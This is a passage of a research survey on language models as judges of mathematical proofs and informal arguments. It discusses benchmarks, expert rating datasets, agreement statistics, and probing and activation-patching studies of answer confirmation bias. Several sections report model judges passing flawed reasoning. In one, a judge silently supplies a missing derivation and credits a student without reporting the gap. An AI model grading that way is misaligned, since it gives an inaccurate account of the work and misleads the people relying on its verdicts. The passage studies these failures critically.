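| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 8.5% | 47 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 43 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 34 points |

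GPT-5.5 scores lower here than the older GPT-5 did on *Hard2Verify*, but these proofs are harder to judge because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a model had given conflicting verdicts. They also counted proofs with only a fixable slip as incorrect, and a lenient judge could reasonably have passed some of those. This strict marking probably explains few of GPT-5.5's mistakes, since 99 of the 112 flawed proofs it passed had errors of reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap or an incomplete argument.

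Some detections were also partly luck. GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when its reason had to match the expert's, with partial credit for a poor match.

GPT-5.5's other mistakes were rejections of 95 valid proofs. In 94 of them it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. Studies of university courses report the same problem. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but agreed with the model only 63% to 67% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps when the course allowed it. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, added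 a more liberal grading policy after their models sometimes failed to recognise valid partial reasoning.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

A computer-checked proof removes the need to judge each step by eye. Someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The proof about the shortest curve would fail this check until somebody proved that a shortest curve exists or explicitly stated its existence as an assumption.

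The check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and any listed assumptions, but not that it means the same thing as the prose. For example, the claim in the prose might be that every whole number has a larger prime, while the formal version is only that some whole number has one. The program will accept a very short proof of the formal version, which leaves the original claim unproved.

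*FormalRx* (2026) shows how easily such mismatches pass the program's check. Claude Sonnet 4 altered about 17,000 faithful translations to produce 70,000 unfaithful ones, and about 56,000 of these (80%) still compiled, meaning the program accepted them as properly formed statements. Somebody therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the prose. If a language model does this, the result again depends on a judge, but the judge has to read a short statement instead of a long proof.

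A formal proof doesn't show that the prose proof it was translated from was sound either, because whoever translates an argument with a gap into Lean has to fill the gap before the proof will compile.

### Whether success on proofs carries over

On olympiad solutions, the best judges are good at detecting whether there is an error, but less good at locating it or deciding how many marks to deduct. On university-level proofs, even the best judge in Kong and colleagues' test passed more than a quarter of the flawed ones. Newer models may well do better. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote more successful proofs for those problems than any model except GPT-5.5, passed 62% of the flawed proofs in the full test.

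*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges matched frontier models on pass-or-fail verdicts for 1% to 10% of the price. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models but up to about 25% more inconsistent. It also found that the wording of the prompt affected every model's accuracy.

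Experts don't always agree when they grade proofs. *GTBench* (2026) had experts and a model grade graduate-level proofs in graph theory. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 between experts and from 0.48 to 0.64 between the model and the experts. The experts used different standards for partial credit, so some of their disagreement with the model is probably also due to different standards.

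These differences are likely to be larger outside mathematics. Mathematicians may disagree about how much detail a proof needs, but they agree that a proof that misses a case is incomplete. An argument for rent control has no comparable standard, and reasonable readers will disagree about whether its evidence supports the conclusion strongly enough. It also has no reference solution or marking scheme, and Ospanov and colleagues' judges did worse without those even on proofs.

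The test results only partly reflect this difficulty. In CELS, the specialists disagreed about 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%), and Recchia and colleagues excluded all of those from the scoring. This is sensible when the aim is a reliable answer key, but the results therefore don't measure how models perform on sentences that divided the experts.

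## Informal arguments rated by experts

Many disputes have no established answer. Philosophers still disagree about free will, lawyers interpret the same court ruling differently, and nobody can look up whether a proposed strategy will work. Researchers who want to test language models as judges of such disputes need some other standard.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress on it by arguing. They propose having experts rate individual arguments, leaving the conclusions open, and testing whether model judges give similar ratings.

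### Judging an argument without settling the question

The proposal depends on the claim that people can agree about how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion, particularly if the argument replies to a specific text. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it breaks down when infinite amounts of good are at stake. His objection is hard to dispute but nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Bob could object instead that our moral reactions to some cases don't depend only on consequences. This objection is more central to the theory, but it relies on intuitions that Alice may not share. People on both sides could accept this assessment of the two objections.

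Cooper and colleagues admit that this claim is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides usually recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks teach those arguments.

Each item in the dataset pairs a position, which is a short text defending some view, with a critique of it. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

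| Scale | What the expert rates |
| --- | --- |
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
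| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength, which is the share of the position that the critique refutes. A critique that fully refutes a minor claim may have a strength of 1 but a centrality near 0, so it gets a low overall rating.

The experts read both the position and the critique fairly literally. If a position has two equally plausible meanings, a critique has to work against both to score well. This favors the position and makes it harder for a rater to give a vague critique a high score by reading a good point into it.

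### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Many philosophers, following David Hume, think this is impossible, because facts about what is the case don't by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. The argument is roughly this:

> Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
> Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
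> So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look factual. According to one critique, it still doesn't get from "is" to "ought", because the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". A rival critique places the "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true. The argument works only if that premise means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a bold moral principle.

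Three experts rated both critiques. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the critique that blames the belief premise:

| Rating | Experts, critique blaming the belief premise | Claude Opus 4, same critique | Experts, critique blaming the truth premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

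To check who is right, suppose that nobody has any moral obligations. Aunt Dahlia could still believe, mistakenly, that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The premise about her belief can therefore be true in a world without obligations, so it is an ordinary fact about her. But if she holds that belief in such a world, the premise that all her beliefs are true must be false, so that premise contains the moral claim.

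Opus 4 didn't make this check. It correctly identified the premise as a description of a belief, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". This explanation, which wasn't in the critique, amounts to the principle that a sentence makes a moral claim if it reports somebody's moral belief. The principle is false, since a historian can report that the Spartans thought they ought to die in battle without agreeing with them. Opus 4 then praised the critique for "recognizing the hidden ought in Premise 1". It had defended a bad argument by adding a false premise, as did the judge that accepted the bridge argument by assuming that engineers only inspect bridges after repairing them.

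Both critiques also correctly conclude that Aunt Dahlia's argument fails, so a judge that checked only this verdict would pass both. This would be similar to answer confirmation bias, but Opus 4's response doesn't show whether it happened here.

Cooper and colleagues describe the case as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, but fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Including examples of rated critiques in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

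### How far the experts agree

The 2025 version of the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and other researchers independently rated some of them.

Cooper and colleagues compared two sets of ratings by averaging the differences across the scales, with half the weight on the overall rating. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, they differed by 0.139 on average. GPT-5, the best judge at the time, differed from Cooper by 0.208. So the experts were closer to each other than the model was to Cooper, but not by a huge margin.

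In a more careful test, four to six experts rated all or most of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were supposed to change a rating only for a reason related to the argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the experts' ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the final group average. Afterwards they were within 0.07, while GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because each expert's own final rating is part of the average.

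Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. They disagreed about how much credit to give vague critiques that pointed towards a good objection they already knew. Cooper and colleagues found this a particular problem with critiques by language models, which sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed a misunderstanding of it. So expert raters, too, are tempted to fill in what the author left out, even when they use a rubric that requires a literal reading.

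Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and another has theirs removed by the government just after birth, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The experts' overall ratings of the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found this comparison.

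The ratings also have flaws. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument begin with the same sentence, yet two of the three experts rated one critique 0 for correctness and the other 1. Under the rubric, a 0 means that every statement is wrong, so the critique rated 0 should have scored higher because of the shared sentence. Cooper and colleagues say that raters often misjudged the proportion of correct claims by eye, and that such disagreements were easy to resolve.

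### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines this dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), with two others. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each.

The ACCoRD index tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, if one copy of a model gives the probability of a claim and another copy gives the probability that this claim and another claim are both true, the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The index uses 567 constraints like this, which the researchers checked by hand. Passing them doesn't show that a model's answers are right, since false answers can also be consistent.

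DTBench contains multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations in which someone has predicted the model's choice or the model is dealing with near-copies of itself. The index uses 407 questions with objectively correct answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the index leaves out another 130 questions about attitudes on disputed problems.

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, where 0 is random guessing. Cooper and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 91, because they expect noise in the human ratings to limit even an excellent judge to about 85 on LMCA. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

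LMCA is the only test in the index of whether a model can judge arguments, so the index measures that ability imprecisely. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly. A model with perfect scores on both of the other tests would need only 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6 overall. Opus 5's index score therefore doesn't show how close the model is to the LMCA ceiling of 85.

### What a high correlation can hide

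According to Epoch AI, an LMCA score is the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The estimated ceiling of 85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

A high correlation shows that a judge usually gives better ratings to the critiques that experts prefer, but the judge can still miss every case of one kind of flaw. Suppose experts give 30 of 100 critiques a 1 and the other 70 a 0, and that five of the 70 fail only because they lack a premise. A judge that gives those five a 1 but otherwise matches the experts detects none of the missing premises. Its correlation with the experts is still 0.89, above the estimated ceiling.

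Correlation also doesn't measure uniform leniency. A judge that moves every expert rating halfway towards 1 turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.4 into 0.7, yet still correlates perfectly with the experts. This matters when a cutoff decides which arguments pass. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests, only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error on the overall ratings than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3. They considered this comparison partly unfair to the models, since knowing the average quality of the critiques isn't much of a skill, and preferred measures based on how a judge ranks critiques of the same position. On their ranking measure, nearly every model beat random guessing, more capable models generally did better, and extended reasoning made little difference.

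One of LMCA's scoring rules makes it a poor measure of how well judges detect missing premises. A critique that only says a claim is unjustified should get a low strength rating unless the claim is obviously suspect, while critiques that give reasons to think the claim is false should usually do much better. The critique "The argument never says what the inspection found" reports a real gap in the bridge argument, but the experts might well rate it low because it gives no reason to think the inspectors found a fault. The rule makes sense for a dataset meant to help with open debates, where anyone can complain that a claim needs more support. But it means a judge could match the experts by giving low ratings to accurate reports of missing premises.

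The score doesn't depend on the judge's explanation either. A judge that rejected the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument for being too short would get as much credit as one that understood what was wrong with the critique.

### Style cues and one main rater

A judge might also do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Except on some early items, the raters didn't see who wrote a critique while rating it, but they could often guess.

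*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives some evidence that an ordinary judge doesn't exploit this pattern. On its test set, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B gave ratings of 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 worthless model-written critiques and to 10% of the 42 worthless human-written ones. A judge that had learned to mark down model-written text would have overrated the model-written critiques less often than the human-written ones. Their fluent and confident style may have raised Qwen's ratings. The selection of critiques could also explain the difference, because the researchers had used other model judges to pick model-written ones, including some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. Rewriting the critiques in different words barely changed Qwen's ratings, so the exact wording wasn't responsible, but the rewrites could have kept the confident tone. After further training on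 expert ratings, Qwen no longer made these extreme overratings on the test set.

The reliance on Cooper's ratings is harder to work around. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques had more than one rater, and more than half were rated by only one person. A high LMCA score partly reflects agreement with Cooper, including about which intuitions are compelling. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

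Cooper also checked her biggest disagreements with the strongest model judges and sometimes revised her ratings. This probably removed some mistakes, but it could also have moved the reference ratings towards the models' ratings. When she did the same for the test with 52 critiques, she felt rereading the arguments had helped much more than seeing the models' verdicts.

### Counterexamples to definitions

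*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested a narrower philosophical skill. Philosophers often propose a definition, look for a case it gets wrong, and then repair the definition. Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 find the counterexamples and repair the definitions, starting from simple definitions of 20 concepts such as "friend" and "to lie". Opus 4.5 and five people then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid. The five were Drucker and Mahowald (a philosopher and a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students.

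One counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun described a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, and everyone accepted it. Another, to the claim that neighbours live close to each other, described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. Two miles can count as close in the countryside, and everyone rejected this counterexample.

On average, the people accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Opus 4.5 disagreed with a person's verdict in 108 of 300 comparisons. In 96 of these, it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. If each person's verdict counts as correct, Opus 4.5 detected 53% of the invalid counterexamples and wrongly rejected 12.5% of the valid ones, a difference of about 40 percentage points.

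Agreement rates alone would not have revealed this leniency. Opus 4.5 agreed with individual raters on 57% to 72% of the counterexamples, and the raters agreed with one another on 57% to 78%. After correction for chance, its agreement with individual raters was slightly higher overall than their agreement with one another. But nearly all its disagreements were on the lenient side, so using it as a judge would mean accepting too many counterexamples by these raters' standards.

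The verdicts are open to dispute, though. Four of the five people rejected a counterexample about children playing make-believe without rules, because they didn't think this was a game. Opus 4.5 accepted it, citing ordinary usage and how psychologists classify play. The fifth person found this plausible, and many dictionaries probably define "game" broadly enough to include it. Opus 4.5 was also judging its own counterexamples, which may have made it more lenient.

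Accepting a bad counterexample can lead to unnecessary changes to a definition. In longer runs with a mixture of models, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after the first two rounds. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that some of the revisions may have addressed problems that didn't exist.

### Judges that agree with one another

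A model's prediction about a legal case can be checked against the court's verdict, but that doesn't show how good the model's reasoning was. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, and GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as a model that always predicted a violation. The quality of its reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was correct.

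Three senior law students rated 60 of the assessments, covering 22 cases, against the court's reasoning. Three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) used the same criteria. One criterion was how comprehensively an assessment handled each of the four steps of the legal test, such as whether the restriction was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

Chance-corrected agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' ratings correlated with the students' average ratings at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they agree with one another but not with people.

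The students agreed more than 0.09 suggests, since 87% of their comparisons were within one point on a five-point scale. They gave mostly high ratings, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. But the low figure also weakens the case against the judges. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the usual formula for averaging gives

reliability of three students' average = 3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

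Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with such an average of at most the square root of this, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is much closer to that limit than to 1. The limit is a rough estimate because it mixes different statistics, but the study can't show that the judges are bad when the ratings it compares them with are this noisy. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no better (0.08) than the students did (0.11).

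Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. Language models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same flaws. If three judges all supply the same missing premise, they will agree and all be wrong. The judges here may share such a pattern, since they tended to mark down the second-to-last step, whereas the students found the most serious shortcomings in the last step, which weighs the restriction against its purpose. In one case the court accepted restrictions on sending printouts to prisoners partly because staff couldn't check large numbers of pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's assessments missed this practical point, as might any judge that knows the legal test but not prisons.

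Lawyers often disagree even when they compare arguments directly. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts picked which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They chose the same one in 100 of 180 pairs, not far above the 90 expected by chance. Both experts and the model judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert did. The model judges may have been responding to something the experts considered unimportant, but the experts agreed so little that it is hard to say who was right.

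Agreement among experts is better evidence that they are right when shared opinions can't explain it. In the discussions that Cooper and colleagues held, experts who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. Sometimes a reason can settle the matter regardless of how many experts agree. For example, the case against the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument would be just as good if every expert had missed it. No comparable reason settles whether make-believe without rules is a game, so the experts' four-to-one vote is most of the evidence there is.

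### Everyday arguments

Studies of everyday arguments are larger, but their reference ratings are often weaker. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models compare pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics and choose the better one on logic, on persuasiveness and on how much it helped to resolve the disagreement. The best model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.493 with human choices. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed or how much room the models had to improve.

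In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) combined 33 earlier datasets into 46 tasks and concluded that assessing argument quality was the hardest of five skills for language models. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.477 out of 1 on this skill, compared with 0.664 on tasks such as identifying which side an argument takes. Larger models also had a smaller advantage on this skill than on the others. The comparison between skills is uncertain because the tasks offer different numbers of possible answers, and a low score may reflect inconsistent labels as well as poor judgement. GPT-4.1 is also much less capable than current models.

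One way to avoid unreliable raters is to calculate the reference scores. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used a formula that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers the score when they attack it. GPT-4o and three other models of its time ranked the arguments, and their rankings correlated only moderately with the formula's. However, every argument starts with the same score, so a badly reasoned argument that nobody attacks can score as high as a good one. The formula therefore can't show whether an argument lacks a premise.

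*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) is the closest work to detecting missing premises in ordinary writing. Annotators marked whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. They counted only unstated claims that take a controversial position, so trivial omissions didn't count. One tweet argues that the COVID vaccine doesn't work because nobody can create a vaccine in 24 hours. It leaves out the claim that somebody created the COVID vaccine in 24 hours, which is false and which few readers would accept if the tweet stated it.

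Even with detailed guidelines, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.516. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this partly to the task's difficulty and partly to real differences in how people reconstruct an argument. They therefore kept the individual votes instead of resolving every disagreement into one official answer.

In a later paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained small classifiers on these tweets. The classifiers' scores stalled at about 0.67 out of 1, and neither more data nor information about the tweets' structure helped. The classifiers reliably identified tweets with nothing missing but rarely assigned high confidence to the judgment that something was missing. They relied on explicit signs of argument and missed links that the reader has to infer. They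 weren't general-purpose language models acting as judges, so the results don't give a detection rate for judges.

Pastor and Oostdijk also trained a model to predict how the five annotators' votes would split. It predicted the majority's answer as accurately as the other models and was better at showing where readers would disagree. A judge could report its findings the same way, for example by estimating that three readers in five would say a premise is missing.

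## What happens in a judge that passes a flaw

A judge that gives full marks to a broken solution may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the flaw and excused it. Sun and colleagues tried to find out which happened with their maths solutions, which had broken reasoning but correct final answers. They suspected answer confirmation bias, the tendency to accept reasoning because its answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists much the same failure among judges' biases as "fallacy oversight".

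Sun and colleagues looked for the bias in what the judges wrote and in the activations of four models with public weights. They then altered those activations to see whether the verdicts changed.

### What the judges wrote

A separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave each judge's extended reasoning two labels, one for the judge's method and one for how it handled the flaw. In independent solving, the judge works out the problem itself and compares its result with the solution. In step tracing, it checks the solution line by line. The second label is blind endorsement if the judge missed the flaw completely, forced rationalisation if it noticed something odd but made up a reason to accept it, and strict rejection if it identified the flaw and deducted marks.

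The judges often solved the problem themselves when a solution was flawed, and did so less when it was sound. If a flawed solution had the right answer, they frequently endorsed or rationalised the flaw. If the answer was wrong, they rarely did. Sun and colleagues show these shares for each model in charts, without exact figures. They do give counts for 100 records that they labelled by hand to check Haiku's work:

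| Label | Records with this label by hand | Haiku gave the same label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent solving | 38 | 29 |
| Step tracing | 62 | 44 |
| Blind endorsement | 23 | 18 |
| Forced rationalisation | 12 | 9 |
| Strict rejection | 65 | 48 |

Haiku's labels matched the researchers' 73% of the time for the method and 75% for the handling of the flaw, or 74% overall. With only two methods to choose from, about half of the method labels would have matched by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement on the method is only about 0.45. Haiku also gave 17 of the 65 strict rejections some other label. It labelled between 44 and 52 cases in this sample as endorsements or rationalisations, whereas the researchers labelled 35 that way, so the charts may overstate how often judges missed or excused a flaw.

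The labels also can't show whether solving the problem first makes a judge careless, because the definition of independent solving already includes careless checking. The instructions to Haiku describe it as getting the right answer, matching it with the student's and then glossing over the student's steps. A judge that solved the problem first and then checked every line carefully would fit neither method.

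Some labels are also doubtful. GPT-5.4's verdict on Jake's shuffled solution about the 52-hour series is labeled a blind endorsement, although GPT-5.4 had noticed the order and called it "not ideal".

Blind endorsement resembles an oversight, and forced rationalisation resembles a silent repair, but the categories don't match exactly. A repair that the judge never writes down looks like blind endorsement. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about Henry's bike ride counts as forced rationalisation, but the repair wasn't silent, because the model mentioned the missing subtraction before excusing it.

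### An equation the student never wrote

GPT-6 Astra's grading of the toy-car problem is a clearer case of silent repair. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks, without working out that number. It describes 20 as the number that, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", and adds that with any other number of trucks this would not be the collection in the question.

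GPT-6 Astra wrote that the student's explanation was mathematically valid and equivalent to this:

t + 2t = 60, so 3t = 60, so t = 20

The first equation fairly translates a condition the student had stated in words. The next two steps are the derivation, which the student never gave and GPT-6 Astra supplied. The model dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary, credited the student with "sufficient, correct mathematical reasoning" and gave a score of 3, without reporting that the derivation was missing.

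Haiku labelled this record as step tracing with forced rationalisation. If that label is right, going through a solution line by line doesn't prevent silent repair, because a judge can replace a weak step with a better one as it reads. But the record of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is only a summary, and the model may have solved the problem in a part that was left out. Even a complete record might not reflect the computation that produced the verdict, which is why Sun and colleagues also examined activations.

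### Reading validity from activations

As a model reads, each layer of its network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(reasoning is valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

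Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that work best on labeled examples, then test the formula on new examples. The model being studied does not change.

Sun and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each solution, just before the judge began its assessment. They divided the solutions into three groups:

- sound solutions that the judge passed
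- flawed solutions that the judge rejected
- flawed solutions that the judge passed, which had fooled it.

Sun and colleagues first trained a probe without the solutions that had fooled the judge. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions from the other two groups, but less than half the time on the solutions that had fooled the judge. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

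A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict, which is always correct in the two groups used for training. Such a probe would fail on exactly the solutions where the verdict is wrong.

Training a probe on all three groups avoids this problem. For GPT-oss-20B, that probe still did little better than chance on the solutions that had fooled the judge, but the average hides large differences between flaws. The table gives the share of flawed solutions that such probes caught, with the difference from the judge's own detection rate in brackets:

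| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | 97.3% (+4 points) | 95.8% (+8) | 98.1% (−2) |
| Missing premise | 66.4% (−2) | 68.0% (+5) | 78.0% (+5) |
| Missing step | 56.9% (+16) | 65.5% (+52) | 70.0% (+33) |
| Shuffled steps | 84.0% (+61) | 84.1% (+67) | 92.5% (+43) |

The probe must have caught at least about 79% of the shuffled solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B as a judge, even if it also caught every one that the judge caught. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the judge. Sun and colleagues infer that the models have the information needed to detect shuffled and missing steps but don't act on it, whereas they do fail to detect missing premises. If they are right, a judge that passes a solution with a missing premise is more likely to have overlooked the gap than to have silently repaired it.

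That inference goes beyond what a probe can show. As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, a probe tests whether information is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Jake's shuffled solution ends with his hours for Wednesday, then gives the answer, 19. A probe trained on such examples could learn that the last line doesn't lead to the answer, even if the model never uses this to identify a fault. The comparison also lacks false-positive rates for each kind of flaw, and a probe that flags more solutions of every kind will catch more flawed ones.

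The choice of training examples can change which kind of failure a probe misses more often. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) examined models' failed attempts to solve problems. One probe missed 81% of the failures in which a single step had made the attempt unrecoverable, but only 47% of those in which another try would have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same activations missed a larger share of the second kind. No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that used only the length of the attempt.

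Sun and colleagues also applied probes at ten evenly spaced points in the judge's extended reasoning, again training them only on solutions that the judge had assessed correctly. In GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that a solution's reasoning was valid stayed near 1 for sound solutions and near 0 for flawed ones that the judge rejected. For flawed solutions that the judge accepted, the estimate began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

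They interpret the climb as the right answer gradually overriding signs of bad reasoning. But if the probe predicts the verdict, the estimate had to end high, because this group contains only solutions the judge passed. The starting estimate is more informative. It was 0.5, so the probe did not yet rate these solutions as sound, and the judge had probably not decided to pass them when it began to reason.

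### Swapping the answer

A probe can't show what causes a verdict. For that, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations while it runs. The procedure was:

1. Take a flawed solution with the right answer that fooled the judge.
2. Make a copy in which the answer is one higher and the reasoning is unchanged.
3. Run the judge on the copy and save its activations at the answer.
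4. Run the judge on the original, but replace its activations at the answer with the saved ones.
5. Let the judge write its assessment, and record whether the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

They did this in all layers at once and, separately, in the one layer where the probe had worked best. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text. The table shows how often the verdict changed:

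| Judge | Answer changed in the text | Patch in all layers | Patch in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The reasoning in the solution stayed the same, so the answer must affect the verdict. Patching every layer is almost the same as editing the text, which explains why those two columns are similar. The results for one layer show that altering a small part of the computation is sometimes enough to change the verdict.

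However, a judge can reject a solution for its wrong answer without noticing any flaw in the reasoning, so this doesn't show that the right answer had kept the judge from noticing the flaw. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GPT-oss-20B called a circular solution to an algebra problem "verbose but essentially correct". After they changed a coefficient in the answer from 21 to 22, it rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong. It still didn't criticise the circular reasoning, but the verdict counts as a strict rejection. The rates in the table therefore include cases where the judge would have missed the flaw anyway, and only some of the changed verdicts are evidence of answer confirmation bias.

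A right answer also can't be the only cause of the failures, because every flawed solution in the main test had a right answer, and the judges still caught some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer and an easily overlooked flaw together cause the failure. The judges also still passed some solutions after the patch. When Sun and colleagues changed the answer to the firefighters' fundraising problem from nine hours to ten, GPT-oss-20B still called the answer correct and passed the solution.

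### Telling the judge that the answer is right

Changing only what a judge believes about the answer is a cleaner test because the solution stays the same. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, which contained no planted errors. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

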